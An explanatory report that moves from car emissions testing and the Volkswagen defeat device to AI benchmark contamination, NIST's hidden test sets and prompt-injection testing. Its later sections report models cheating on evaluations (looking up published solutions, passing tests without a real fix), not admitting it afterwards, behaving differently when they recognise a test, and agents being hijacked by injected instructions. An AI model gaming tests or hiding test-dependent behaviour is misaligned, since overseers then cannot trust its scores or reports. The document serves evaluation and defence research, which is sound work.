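Between 2001 and 2017, the official CO2 emissions of new cars in Europe fell much faster than their real emissions. The average official figure fell from 170 grams per kilometre to 119, and manufacturers met their 2015 target two years early. Tietge and colleagues compared the official figures with the fuel used by about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Their 15 sources included fuel-card companies, motoring magazines and a German website where drivers log their refuelling. Real CO2 emissions were about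 8% above the official figure in 2001 and 39% above it in 2017. Applying these percentages to the official averages gives real emissions of about 184 grams in 2001 and 165 in 2017, a fall of about a tenth, compared with almost a third for the official figure.

Drivers who log their fuel online are not a random sample, but the German website's figures agreed with those from a household survey designed to represent the population. The gap also grew in all 15 sources, a trend that a constant bias could not produce.

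Tietge and colleagues attribute most of the growth in the gap to manufacturers optimising cars for the test cycle and exploiting loopholes in the procedure. One loophole was that manufacturers supplied their own settings for the resistance of the test rollers. Independent laboratories measured higher values. By one estimate, the manufacturers' settings account for more than a third of the gap. Another estimate attributes more than half of it to the tolerances allowed during the laboratory test. The gap also tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, as one would expect if engineers tuned each new generation to the test.

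Some of the growth had more innocent causes. Systems that switch the engine off when the car stops save fuel on the road, but they save more in the test because the car is stationary for so much of it. Air conditioning also became standard, and the test did not include the fuel it uses.

Manufacturers could do most of this legally. Tietge and colleagues estimate that the extra fuel cost the average buyer about €400 a year, and cite an estimate that 11 countries lost about €10 billion in vehicle tax in 2016. The gap stopped growing after 2015. They suggest several possible reasons, including that manufacturers had run out of loopholes.

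### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen broke the law on emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and asthma attacks. Volkswagen's own account, *The Emissions Issue*, starts with a 2005 decision to sell many more diesel cars in the United States. The strictest US standard allowed 31 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, about a sixth of what Europe then allowed. Reducing NOx in a diesel engine tends to make something else worse, such as CO2 emissions. According to Volkswagen, a group in engine development, below board level, could not solve this problem within the project's time and budget and changed the engine software instead. Volkswagen published this account while it faced lawsuits and investigations, so it had reasons to limit how many people were blamed.

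The software detected when the car was being tested. It used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notice quoted in Autocar's *VW emissions scandal*. A laboratory test is easy for a program to recognise because it is identical every time. The car runs for many minutes at known speeds, and nobody needs to steer. When the inputs matched the test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. US law calls such software a defeat device.

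Regulators did not discover this with their standard test, which the cars passed. The ICCT commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on American roads, with a budget of about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the engineers fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California, through cities, on highways and up and down hills. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

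WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that two of the cars were Volkswagens. One exceeded the NOx standard by a factor of 15 to 35 on the five routes, and the other by a factor of 5 to 20. Both met the standard in the California regulator's laboratory. The road tests started with a warm engine, which should have made emissions lower than in the laboratory, where the engine started cold.

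The remaining car, from another manufacturer, met the standard on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit in hilly country. A high reading on the road therefore does not prove cheating. Thompson and colleagues cautioned that results from three cars might not apply to diesels in general, and they did not identify the cause of the high emissions.

Finding the cause took more than another year. Volkswagen treated the discrepancy as a technical problem. It repeated the road tests, confirmed the high readings and offered to recalibrate the engines. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board kept investigating and demanded an explanation, according to the board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September 2015, and the EPA made this public on 18 September. A week later the EPA announced that it would screen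 for defeat devices in its routine oversight.

The first US notice covered about 482,000 cars. The US total rose to about 590,000 when the EPA added models with larger engines, and Volkswagen put the number worldwide at around eleven million. The company set aside €16.2 billion in its 2015 accounts. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

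Most of the cars were in Europe, where studies had reported high on-road NOx emissions from diesels for several years but regulators had not acted, according to DieselNet, a technical publication on diesel engines. The problem went well beyond Volkswagen. ICCT (2017) summarised a study of 11 major markets, in which diesel cars and vans that had passed their laboratory tests emitted on average 2.3 times the NOx limit in real driving.

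### A new cycle and a test on the road

The EU had started work on a remedy before the scandal, when the European Commission set up a working group on road testing in January 2011. The first of the resulting rules was *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016), in which the Commission acknowledged that successive limits had reduced other pollutants but not NOx from diesels.

The remedy was two new tests, which both took effect in September 2017. The Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) replaced the NEDC as the laboratory test. The car still follows a fixed speed trace on rollers, but the speeds are higher, the acceleration is sharper, and the manufacturer has less discretion. In the Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test, a tester mounts a portable measurement system on the car and drives it for 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic, covering roughly equal distances in town,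 on country roads and on motorways. The tester chooses the route and the day, so no two tests are identical.

Deciding whether a car had passed was harder from such a drive than from a laboratory test. Regulators at first allowed two methods of analysing the data. One divided the trip into overlapping stretches and used those that counted as normal driving. The other sorted the data by power at the wheels. If a trip satisfied the requirements under only one method, the manufacturer had to do another test. In 2018 the Commission replaced both methods with a simpler calculation.

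Regulators also had to decide how far a car could exceed the laboratory limit on the road. They multiplied the limit by a conformity factor:

road limit = conformity factor × laboratory limit

For diesel cars the laboratory limit is 80 mg of NOx per kilometre, which gives the following road limits.

| Stage | Start date | Conformity factor for NOx | Road limit for a diesel car (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
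| Euro 6d-TEMP | September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| Euro 6d | January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| Euro 6e | September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 |

The Commission justified the factors by measurement uncertainty, since portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones. This uncertainty explains only part of the original factor of 2.1. DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to the road tests, reports that the Commission's scientists put the necessary margin for NOx at 32% in 2020 and 23% in 2021. Much of the rest of the factor gave manufacturers time to adapt. The 10% margin in Euro 6e came with a new way of calculating the results, so the drop from 23% does not mean that the instruments became twice as accurate in two years.

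### The cities' lawsuit

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court. The cities had restricted traffic to reduce air pollution, and argued that the Commission could not replace the limit in the law with a weaker one. In December 2018 the General Court agreed (General Court of the European Union, 2018, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris*). It held that the Euro 6 limits were an essential element of the legislation, so the Commission had no power to change them, and that cars had to meet them in real driving. The court said that technical constraints might justify some adjustment, but that a difference this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the standard.

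The court annulled the factors but left the conditions for the road test in force. It also kept the factors in effect temporarily, to give lawmakers time to replace them. The Commission proposed a law to restore them. The European Parliament wanted to abolish them by the end of September 2022, but the member states' governments thought the measuring instruments were too inaccurate for that. The two sides were still deadlocked in April 2021.

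On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022), in *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, dismissed the cities' actions as inadmissible. It reasoned that the factors did not directly concern the cities, because the approval rules govern which cars manufacturers may sell and do not prevent a city from restricting traffic. It did not decide whether the Commission had been entitled to set the factors. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) later removed much of the reason for the dispute by treating the remaining 10% as an allowance for instrument error rather than a higher limit.

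### Whether real emissions fell

The evidence on NOx is encouraging. According to DieselNet, the road test forced manufacturers to install more robust exhaust treatment, and far more diesels now comply under most operating conditions. DieselNet also credits the test with the spread of particle filters in petrol cars. *On-Road NOx Emissions Evaluation of the Repair Effectiveness for Recalled Volkswagen Group* (Bishop, 2021) found that NOx emissions from existing Volkswagen cars in the United States were 91% lower after full repair.

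There has been less progress on CO2 emissions, for which the road test sets no limit. The gap between official and real figures was much smaller when the new laboratory cycle began, but it then widened again. Among cars registered in Germany, it grew from 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022, according to an ICCT study reported in e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. Auto Express' *Real world and official fuel economy gap grows* reported an early warning from the ICCT that the new procedure had its own loopholes.

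This contrast suggests, but does not prove, that the road test reduced NOx emissions. A manufacturer can remove most NOx with better exhaust treatment, whereas cutting CO2 means burning less fuel. Manufacturers were also under much closer scrutiny over diesel NOx after 2015.

### What stayed fixed

A road test counts only if the trip stays within set limits. The temperature must be between −7 and 35 °C, the altitude no more than 1,300 metres, and the driving neither too aggressive nor too gentle. The rules also cap the total climb, which excludes some of the steep driving in which the West Virginia team measured very high emissions. At first the rules also excluded cold starts, an important source of pollution in towns, but the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1154* (2017) added them to the test.

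Manufacturers can still design a car to be clean within these boundaries and less clean outside them, but the boundaries cover far more driving conditions than a single speed trace. The Commission also recognised that one road test at approval cannot cover all traffic and weather. Cars must therefore keep meeting the limits for five years or 100,000 km, and independent parties may test them. Under the 2023 rules, manufacturers must give these testers documents that help them distinguish a possible defeat device from a declared change in emission control, such as one made to protect the engine. After a transition period, new models must also signal when a declared change is active.

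The road test still relies on the laboratory cycle. A trip is valid only if enough of it has CO2 emissions close to the car's laboratory values. If the car emits much more CO2 on the trip than in the laboratory, the calculation reduces its measured NOx, on the assumption that the drive was unusually demanding.

Regulators still need the fixed cycle to compare cars, because road results vary with how and when a car is driven. In 2016 the Spanish motoring website km77 lowered the top speed in its road test to 120 km/h and began setting off later in the day, when traffic was heavier. Tietge and colleagues found that for the 20 cars km77 tested under both procedures, the gap between road and official fuel consumption shrank by an average of 18 percentage points. The cars had not changed, so a tax based on such results would depend partly on the tester's habits. Tietge and colleagues recommend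 adjusting the official figures on consumer labels to reflect average road use, and collecting real consumption data from meters in the cars.

The EU has begun to use such data to correct the fixed test. A plug-in hybrid's official CO2 figure depends on the share of its driving assumed to be electric, and the Commission accepts that the old share was far too high. The formula contains a reference distance, and raising it lowers the assumed share. According to ICCT's *Euro 6e* (2022), the distance rises from 800 km to 2,200 km and then to 4,260 km. The last increase applies to new vehicle types from January 2027, and the Commission planned to base it on readings from fuel meters in customers' cars.

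## How AI benchmarks leak and how hidden test sets respond

Carmakers designed engines around a test cycle deliberately, but a company can train a language model on a benchmark's answers by accident, because the training text comes from the web, where many benchmark questions and answers are posted. This is a form of contamination, which means that test material is in a model's training data or available to it during the test. A score can also exaggerate a model's ability if the developer tunes the model to suit one test or publishes only the best result from many versions, or if the model takes a shortcut that produces the required result without doing the task. Hiding the questions helps with only some of these problems.

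### What SWE-bench Verified and Cybench measure

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair software. Each task comes from a problem that users reported in one of 12 open-source projects and its programmers later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own. A script then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other set already passes on the old code and must still pass, which checks that the change broke nothing else. The model solves a task only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks solved.

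The first version of the benchmark, from 2023, contained many unfair tasks. OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and in 2024 published the 500 that passed, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Cybench tests models' hacking skills with 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges taken from four competitions for people. Each challenge hides a secret string, the flag, behind a vulnerable program or in a set of files. The model must find and submit the flag, and its score is the share of challenges it solves.

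The answers to both benchmarks are on the web. Later versions of the open-source projects contain the fixes, and competitors post walkthroughs of hacking challenges after a competition ends.

### What CAISI found in its logs

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, has run both benchmarks on many models. In late 2025 it built a tool that uses language models to read the test logs and flag tasks that a model had solved in an unintended way. People then checked each successful case. Hamin and Edelman, who introduced the results, call such solutions evaluation cheating, meaning that a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, regardless of what the model understood or intended.

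| Benchmark | Shortcut that worked | Share of logs (lower bound) | Models and number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding a published solution online | 0.3% | GPT-5 (3), o3 (1) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reading a later version of the code | 0.1% | o3 (2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing the tests without a real fix | 0.2% | o4-mini (5) |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashing the target instead of using the specified flaw | 4.8% | Several, including Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o |

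GPT-5, GPT-4o and the models whose names begin with "o" are OpenAI's, and Opus 4 is Anthropic's. CAISI found no successful online lookups on Cybench by the other nine models it checked, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It also found none on SWE-bench Verified by GPT-5, Opus 4, o4-mini or DeepSeek's R1-0528.

Two tasks out of 498 add only 0.4 percentage points to o3's score on SWE-bench Verified, and five add one point to o4-mini's. Scores on CVE-Bench, which tests models on exploiting known software flaws, were affected more because CAISI's version had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag, some in most of their attempts, and no guess succeeded.

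Some of the faults were CAISI's own. It had accidentally left a Cybench flag in a configuration file that models could open. It had also run SWE-bench Verified with internet access, so that models could install software they needed, while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify which setting to use, and CAISI learned of the difference from other evaluators' published logs. Two evaluators could therefore report scores on the same questions, marked in the same way, when only one had given models internet access.

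CAISI now runs coding tests offline, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. In cyber tests, it lets models install software and visit a list of approved sites. It also rewrote several benchmarks' instructions, which had been vague about what was forbidden. Tests without internet access may understate what a model can do, since programmers and hackers would have that access in practice. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) once gave models internet access as standard in its cyber tests but no longer does, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

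CAISI's logs came from models that are now old. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, every model tested tried to cheat on some of the cyber tasks. GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. UK AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating. By contrast, in an earlier experiment described in CAISI's *Background*, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks, and the more capable models generally cheated more. UK AISI suspects that how a developer trains a model matters a good deal.

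UK AISI also asked the models about their conduct afterwards. The models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Evaluators therefore have to read the logs, which delays the results.

### Whether the two benchmarks still mean anything

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. It had audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The most common fault was hidden tests that rejected correct solutions. In one task, the tests required a function name that the problem description did not mention, so a model could fix the problem and still fail.

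That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, which accounted for about six points of its score. On one of them, its written reasoning drew on the release notes of a later version of the software, which describe a feature that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or word-for-word details of the problem.

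OpenAI published examples of memorized answers but no rate, so it is unclear how much of any model's score came from memory. Scale AI, a company that tests models, measured the effect of having answers available during a test. CAISI reports that models' scores fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks. OpenAI now recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found less contamination but still some.

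The problem with Cybench is instead that the best models solve all of it. *Section 3*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 100% on the 35 challenges Anthropic ran, up from 89% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative about the strongest models. In its September 2026 summary of newer models' cyber abilities, it named four other tests.

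Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that scores close to the maximum had confused comparisons between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two models scored alike on several cyber benchmarks, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), several organisations were building harder cyber benchmarks by mid-2026. Cybench can still show that a weaker model lacks a skill, but a regulator worried about the strongest models seldom needs to know that.

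### Tuning to the test and choosing the best score

Contamination gives a model the answers to particular questions. Tuning to the test adjusts the model to the kind of question on a test, or to whatever earns points, and a developer can do this without seeing the actual questions.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model gains from training on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. Large developers received far more of the resulting conversations than small ones. The researchers trained one model on different mixtures of data and tested it on requests typical of the site. It won 23.5% of comparisons against a reference model when the mixture contained no Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of it. Developers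 can similarly tune a defence to a stored list of attacks, but the defence may then fail against new ones.

The study also documented selective reporting. Before Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, it tested 27 private versions on the site, and developers could choose which of their scores became public. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the versions' true level. A developer who published only that score would gain an advantage without improving its model. The site's operators disputed parts of the study and replied that any developer was free to test versions before release, but that would not remove the bias in the published score.

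### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness doesn't require leaked questions, but it can combine with leaks. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, and obtained the answers.

The most recent figures come from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic ran an automated audit, in which a program puts the model in many situations and records what it does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports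 that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

*Evaluation Awareness*, another set of notes on Anthropic's reports, gives an April 2026 figure of about 29% for Mythos Preview. This figure is not directly comparable, because it counts transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this changed its behavior. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

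cheema objects that Anthropic's figures show how often awareness affected a choice but not how much, or whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. The evidence on this is mixed. A blog post by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a task that tempts models to take a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, and in 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely changed the behaviour of the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it complicates reports such as Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheat far less, since some of the improvement may appear only when a model thinks it is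 in a test.

By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable decisions in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. On this evidence, a model that guesses a test's purpose wrongly can look more dangerous than it is.

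Either way, the regulator learns how the model behaves in tests, when it wants to know how the model behaves outside them. This matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether a model follows rules when nobody seems to be checking. It matters less for tests of skill, because a model that recognises a hacking challenge still has to solve it, although it might deliberately underperform.

Expert-led tests are vulnerable too. A model can't have memorised questions that an expert improvises, but it can still recognise them as a test, because customers rarely spend four weeks asking about one dangerous subject from every angle. The earlier calculations for expert testing assumed that every hour had the same chance of finding a flaw. If a model misbehaves only in situations it classifies as real, and it recognises the experts' scenarios as tests, that chance is close to zero in every hour. Hiring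 more teams would not help much, because the model could recognise their tests as well.

An expert, unlike a script, can build a better scenario if a model remarks that the current one looks artificial. But models don't always remark on it. In its June 2026 report on Mythos 5, Anthropic described rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its own assessment the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

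Realistic scenarios are also hard to build. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied Petri, an auditing program that adapts its messages to the model's replies, as a human expert would. They measured how hard its transcripts were to tell apart from real use, on a scale where higher is more realistic. Audits for cheating scored 4.6%. Giving the auditor instructions, tools and code from real deployments raised this to 32.8%, but the audits were still fairly easy to spot. The added realism did not significantly change how often the models cheated.

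Regulators caught Volkswagen's software with the help of engineers who drove the cars on ordinary roads. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a record of what it does for real customers. OpenAI considers such evidence less vulnerable to models recognizing that they are being tested, but says that outside evaluators generally cannot get it because users' conversations are private, so for now the companies hold the best evidence about their own models.

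### NIST's sequestered tests

In July 2026 NIST started the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme aimed at contamination. It uses sequestered tests, in which the body that runs the test withholds the questions from developers. AITE is separate from NIST's draft guidance on how organisations should run automated benchmarks, which doesn't concern secret questions.

In NIST's procedure, a data provider supplies a data set that nobody else can obtain and a task to perform on it, and a model provider volunteers a model. Both must accept a participation agreement and NIST's rules, and the model must work with NIST's software interface. NIST runs the models on the hidden data in order of arrival and scores every model on a given task with the same metric. It then publishes the model's name, the task, the score and its uncertainty, according to the road map by NIST (2026). The model provider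 learns how its own and other models did, but never gets the questions. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the agency protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material.

NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tests, in which a model receives an image with some text and must answer in text.

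| Test | Why it is useful | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Specialists now tune these tiny electronic devices largely by trial and error | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Human genome variant curation | Carefully checked DNA variants let laboratories validate clinical tests | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety event recognition | People cannot watch large numbers of camera feeds continuously | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

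The common scoring still depends on somebody's judgement. A detection cost function in its usual form is

cost = *C*<sub>miss</sub> · *P*<sub>miss</sub> · *P*<sub>event</sub> + *C*<sub>false</sub> · *P*<sub>false</sub> · (1 − *P*<sub>event</sub>)

where the *C* terms are the costs of missing an event and of raising a false alarm, *P*<sub>miss</sub> and *P*<sub>false</sub> are the model's rates of each error, and *P*<sub>event</sub> is how often events occur. In an invented example, events appear in 5% of images. One model misses 20% of them and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other images. A second misses only 5% but raises false alarms on 10%. If both errors cost one unit, the first model is better, with a cost of 0.029 against 0.098. If a miss costs 100 units, the second is better, with 0.35 against 1.02. Fixing the metric guarantees that NIST treats the models alike, but the person who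 chose the costs has partly decided which of them wins.

NIST plans four phases and gives no dates for the later ones. In the first, it will accept very few additional tests and models while it practises working with outsiders. In the second, it will add a small number, chosen to widen the range of subjects, and in the third it will add a large number. In the fourth, the programme will keep growing as needs change. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks and a fully automated system that can hold sensitive operational data. The programme launched with three tests and results for one example model, and NIST scheduled the first evaluation period to begin in August 2026.

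So far AITE is a small scientific service, not a safety regime. None of its tests covers dangerous abilities or misconduct, and NIST warns against expecting results to carry over to new data and tasks. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor score can stay away. But NIST posts results for every system submitted, which makes it harder for a company to test 27 versions privately and publish the results of only one.

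### What secrecy costs

People found the faults in SWE-bench Verified because it was public. OpenAI's engineers read the tests and saw that some rejected correct work. Users noticed that models could find later fixes in the code history supplied with a task, then checked published logs to see how much this had affected the ranking. With a hidden test, only the holder and the data provider can find such faults, and a developer who suspects that a question is faulty cannot check. CAISI suggests publishing the logs for a representative sample of tasks while keeping the rest secret. That would expose mistakes common to the whole test, but not a bad question in the hidden part.

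Everyone also has to trust the holder of a hidden test set. Developers hand over valuable models, and competitors must believe that nobody has passed the questions to a favoured firm. NIST has less reason to favour a firm than a company would. A data provider may have a conflict of interest, since it knows the questions in its own data set and might also build models or have a commercial partner that does.

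Hidden questions wear out as well. Every score NIST returns tells the developer a little about whether its latest change suited those particular questions, even if the developer never sees them. Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions and that a developer submits 20 versions of a model, all of which would answer 80% of such questions correctly in the long run. Chance gives each score a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points:

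√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013

If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 versions will on average score about 2.4 points too high. With 10,000 questions, the excess falls to about 0.7 points. A developer that then builds its next 20 versions on the best one repeats the process, and some of the apparent progress will come only from fitting the hidden questions.

The holder of a hidden test set can limit how often each developer submits, or return only rounded scores, but a developer that honestly wants to find its model's weaknesses then learns less. The holder can also replace old questions with new ones. This costs money, and scores from different years are then not quite comparable unless the holder tests the older models again.

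## The same AI agent tested with old and with newly written attacks

A stored list of attacks goes out of date even if no developer has trained on it, because attackers keep writing new ones. An experiment that CAISI published in January 2025 shows how much difference new attacks can make. CAISI tested an AI agent with existing attacks, then with attacks that red-teamers wrote specifically for that agent.

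The experiment concerned agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or web page. The agent cannot reliably tell these instructions from its user's, so it may follow them and, for example, send the user's files to a stranger.

### How AgentDojo measures hijacking

CAISI used *AgentDojo*, a testing framework from ETH Zurich (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four environments: an office workspace with email, a calendar and file storage; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. User tasks are ordinary requests, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks are the attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The framework pairs every user task with every injection task within each environment. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks,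 which makes 240 test cases. The first version had 629 cases across all four environments. More recent work, such as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), reports over 900.

In each case, the framework inserts the attack into material the agent will come across while doing the user's task. When the agent finishes, code checks the simulated environment to see, for instance, whether money has left the account. Each case counts once towards the attack success rate. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because an attack that hijacked the agent might hijack the judge too.

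The 2024 tests also measured how often agents completed the user's task, since an agent that does nothing is safe from hijacking. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack. One likely reason is that weaker models often tried to follow the attacker's instructions but failed. A low attack success rate can therefore result from a model's lack of ability.

AgentDojo fixes the tasks and the scoring but not the attacks. Developers can easily tune a defence to any fixed set of attacks, so AgentDojo's designers wanted testers to add their own, as CAISI did.

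### From 11% to 81%

The agent in CAISI's experiment ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that best resisted hijacking on AgentDojo. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, this version was much more robust against existing attacks than the previous one. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then used a random subset of the workspace's user tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and measured the attacks' success on user tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

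The 81% is more credible because the red-teamers measured it on tasks they had held back. If they had used the tasks they practised on, the figure might have reflected tricks that worked only on those tasks, just as a developer can tune a model to one test. The red-teamers wrote the new attacks for the workspace environment, but the attacks also worked in the other three. CAISI concluded that real attackers may succeed without knowing much about the system they are attacking.

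A regulator that used only the existing attacks would have reported that about one attempt in nine succeeded, when a skilled team could succeed four times in five. It would also have recorded the new version as a large improvement in security. That may have been true, but the 81% figure covers only one model, and confirming the improvement would require attacking the older version just as hard.

AgentDojo's list of attacker goals had gaps as well. CAISI added tasks in which the attacker tries to run a program on the user's computer, steal data in bulk or send personalised phishing emails to the user's contacts. It frequently got the agent to follow the attacker's instructions in all three kinds of task. CAISI also had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's existing test cases.

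The 70-point gap comes from one team's work on one model that is now old, and it would not necessarily be the same in other tests. Better existing attacks or less skilled red-teamers would have made it smaller.

### One attempt or twenty-five

AgentDojo tries each attack once, but attackers can usually send more than one malicious email. CAISI therefore tried the attacks for five injection tasks 25 times each. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The mean success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25.

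An attacker who keeps trying might be expected to do better than that. If every attempt has the same, independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.57 and *n* = 25, the chance of failing every time is 0.43^25, which is less than one in a billion, so the rate should have been almost exactly 100%.

The average success rate over 25 attempts was only 80% because the rates differed between tasks. As an invented example, if five tasks had success rates of 95%, 95%, 89%, 4% and 2%, their average would also be 57%. Over 25 attempts, the first three would almost certainly succeed at least once, while the other two would reach 64% and 40%, for an average of about 81%. CAISI's actual results also varied widely between tasks. Running a malicious program, one of the most dangerous tasks, had a high success rate. Stealing large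 amounts of data had a low one, but CAISI warns against ignoring it because it would do far more damage than sending a harmless email.

Later figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. Evidently some attacks almost never worked, however often testers repeated them.

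Repetition can even make a simple method look as effective as a sophisticated one. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 plain harmful requests to one of Meta's Llama 2 models, without a jailbreak, and sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that makes responses highly variable. For 83% of the requests, at least one response complied. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but most of the other jailbreaks in the earlier study had scored below 60%.

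The right number of attack attempts in a test depends on how the agent is used. One attempt may be realistic if the first failure alerts the victim, but 25 is a modest number for an agent that reads thousands of emails a day and doesn't report suspicious ones.

### A contest with the same rules for every model

CAISI's red-teamers concentrated on a single model, so their result cannot rank models. A contest in which many people attack many models under the same rules can do so, at least roughly. Gray Swan held one with UK AISI, CAISI and several AI companies, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

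Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and show no sign of it in its final answer to the user. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model that was not shown the attack scored the final answer.

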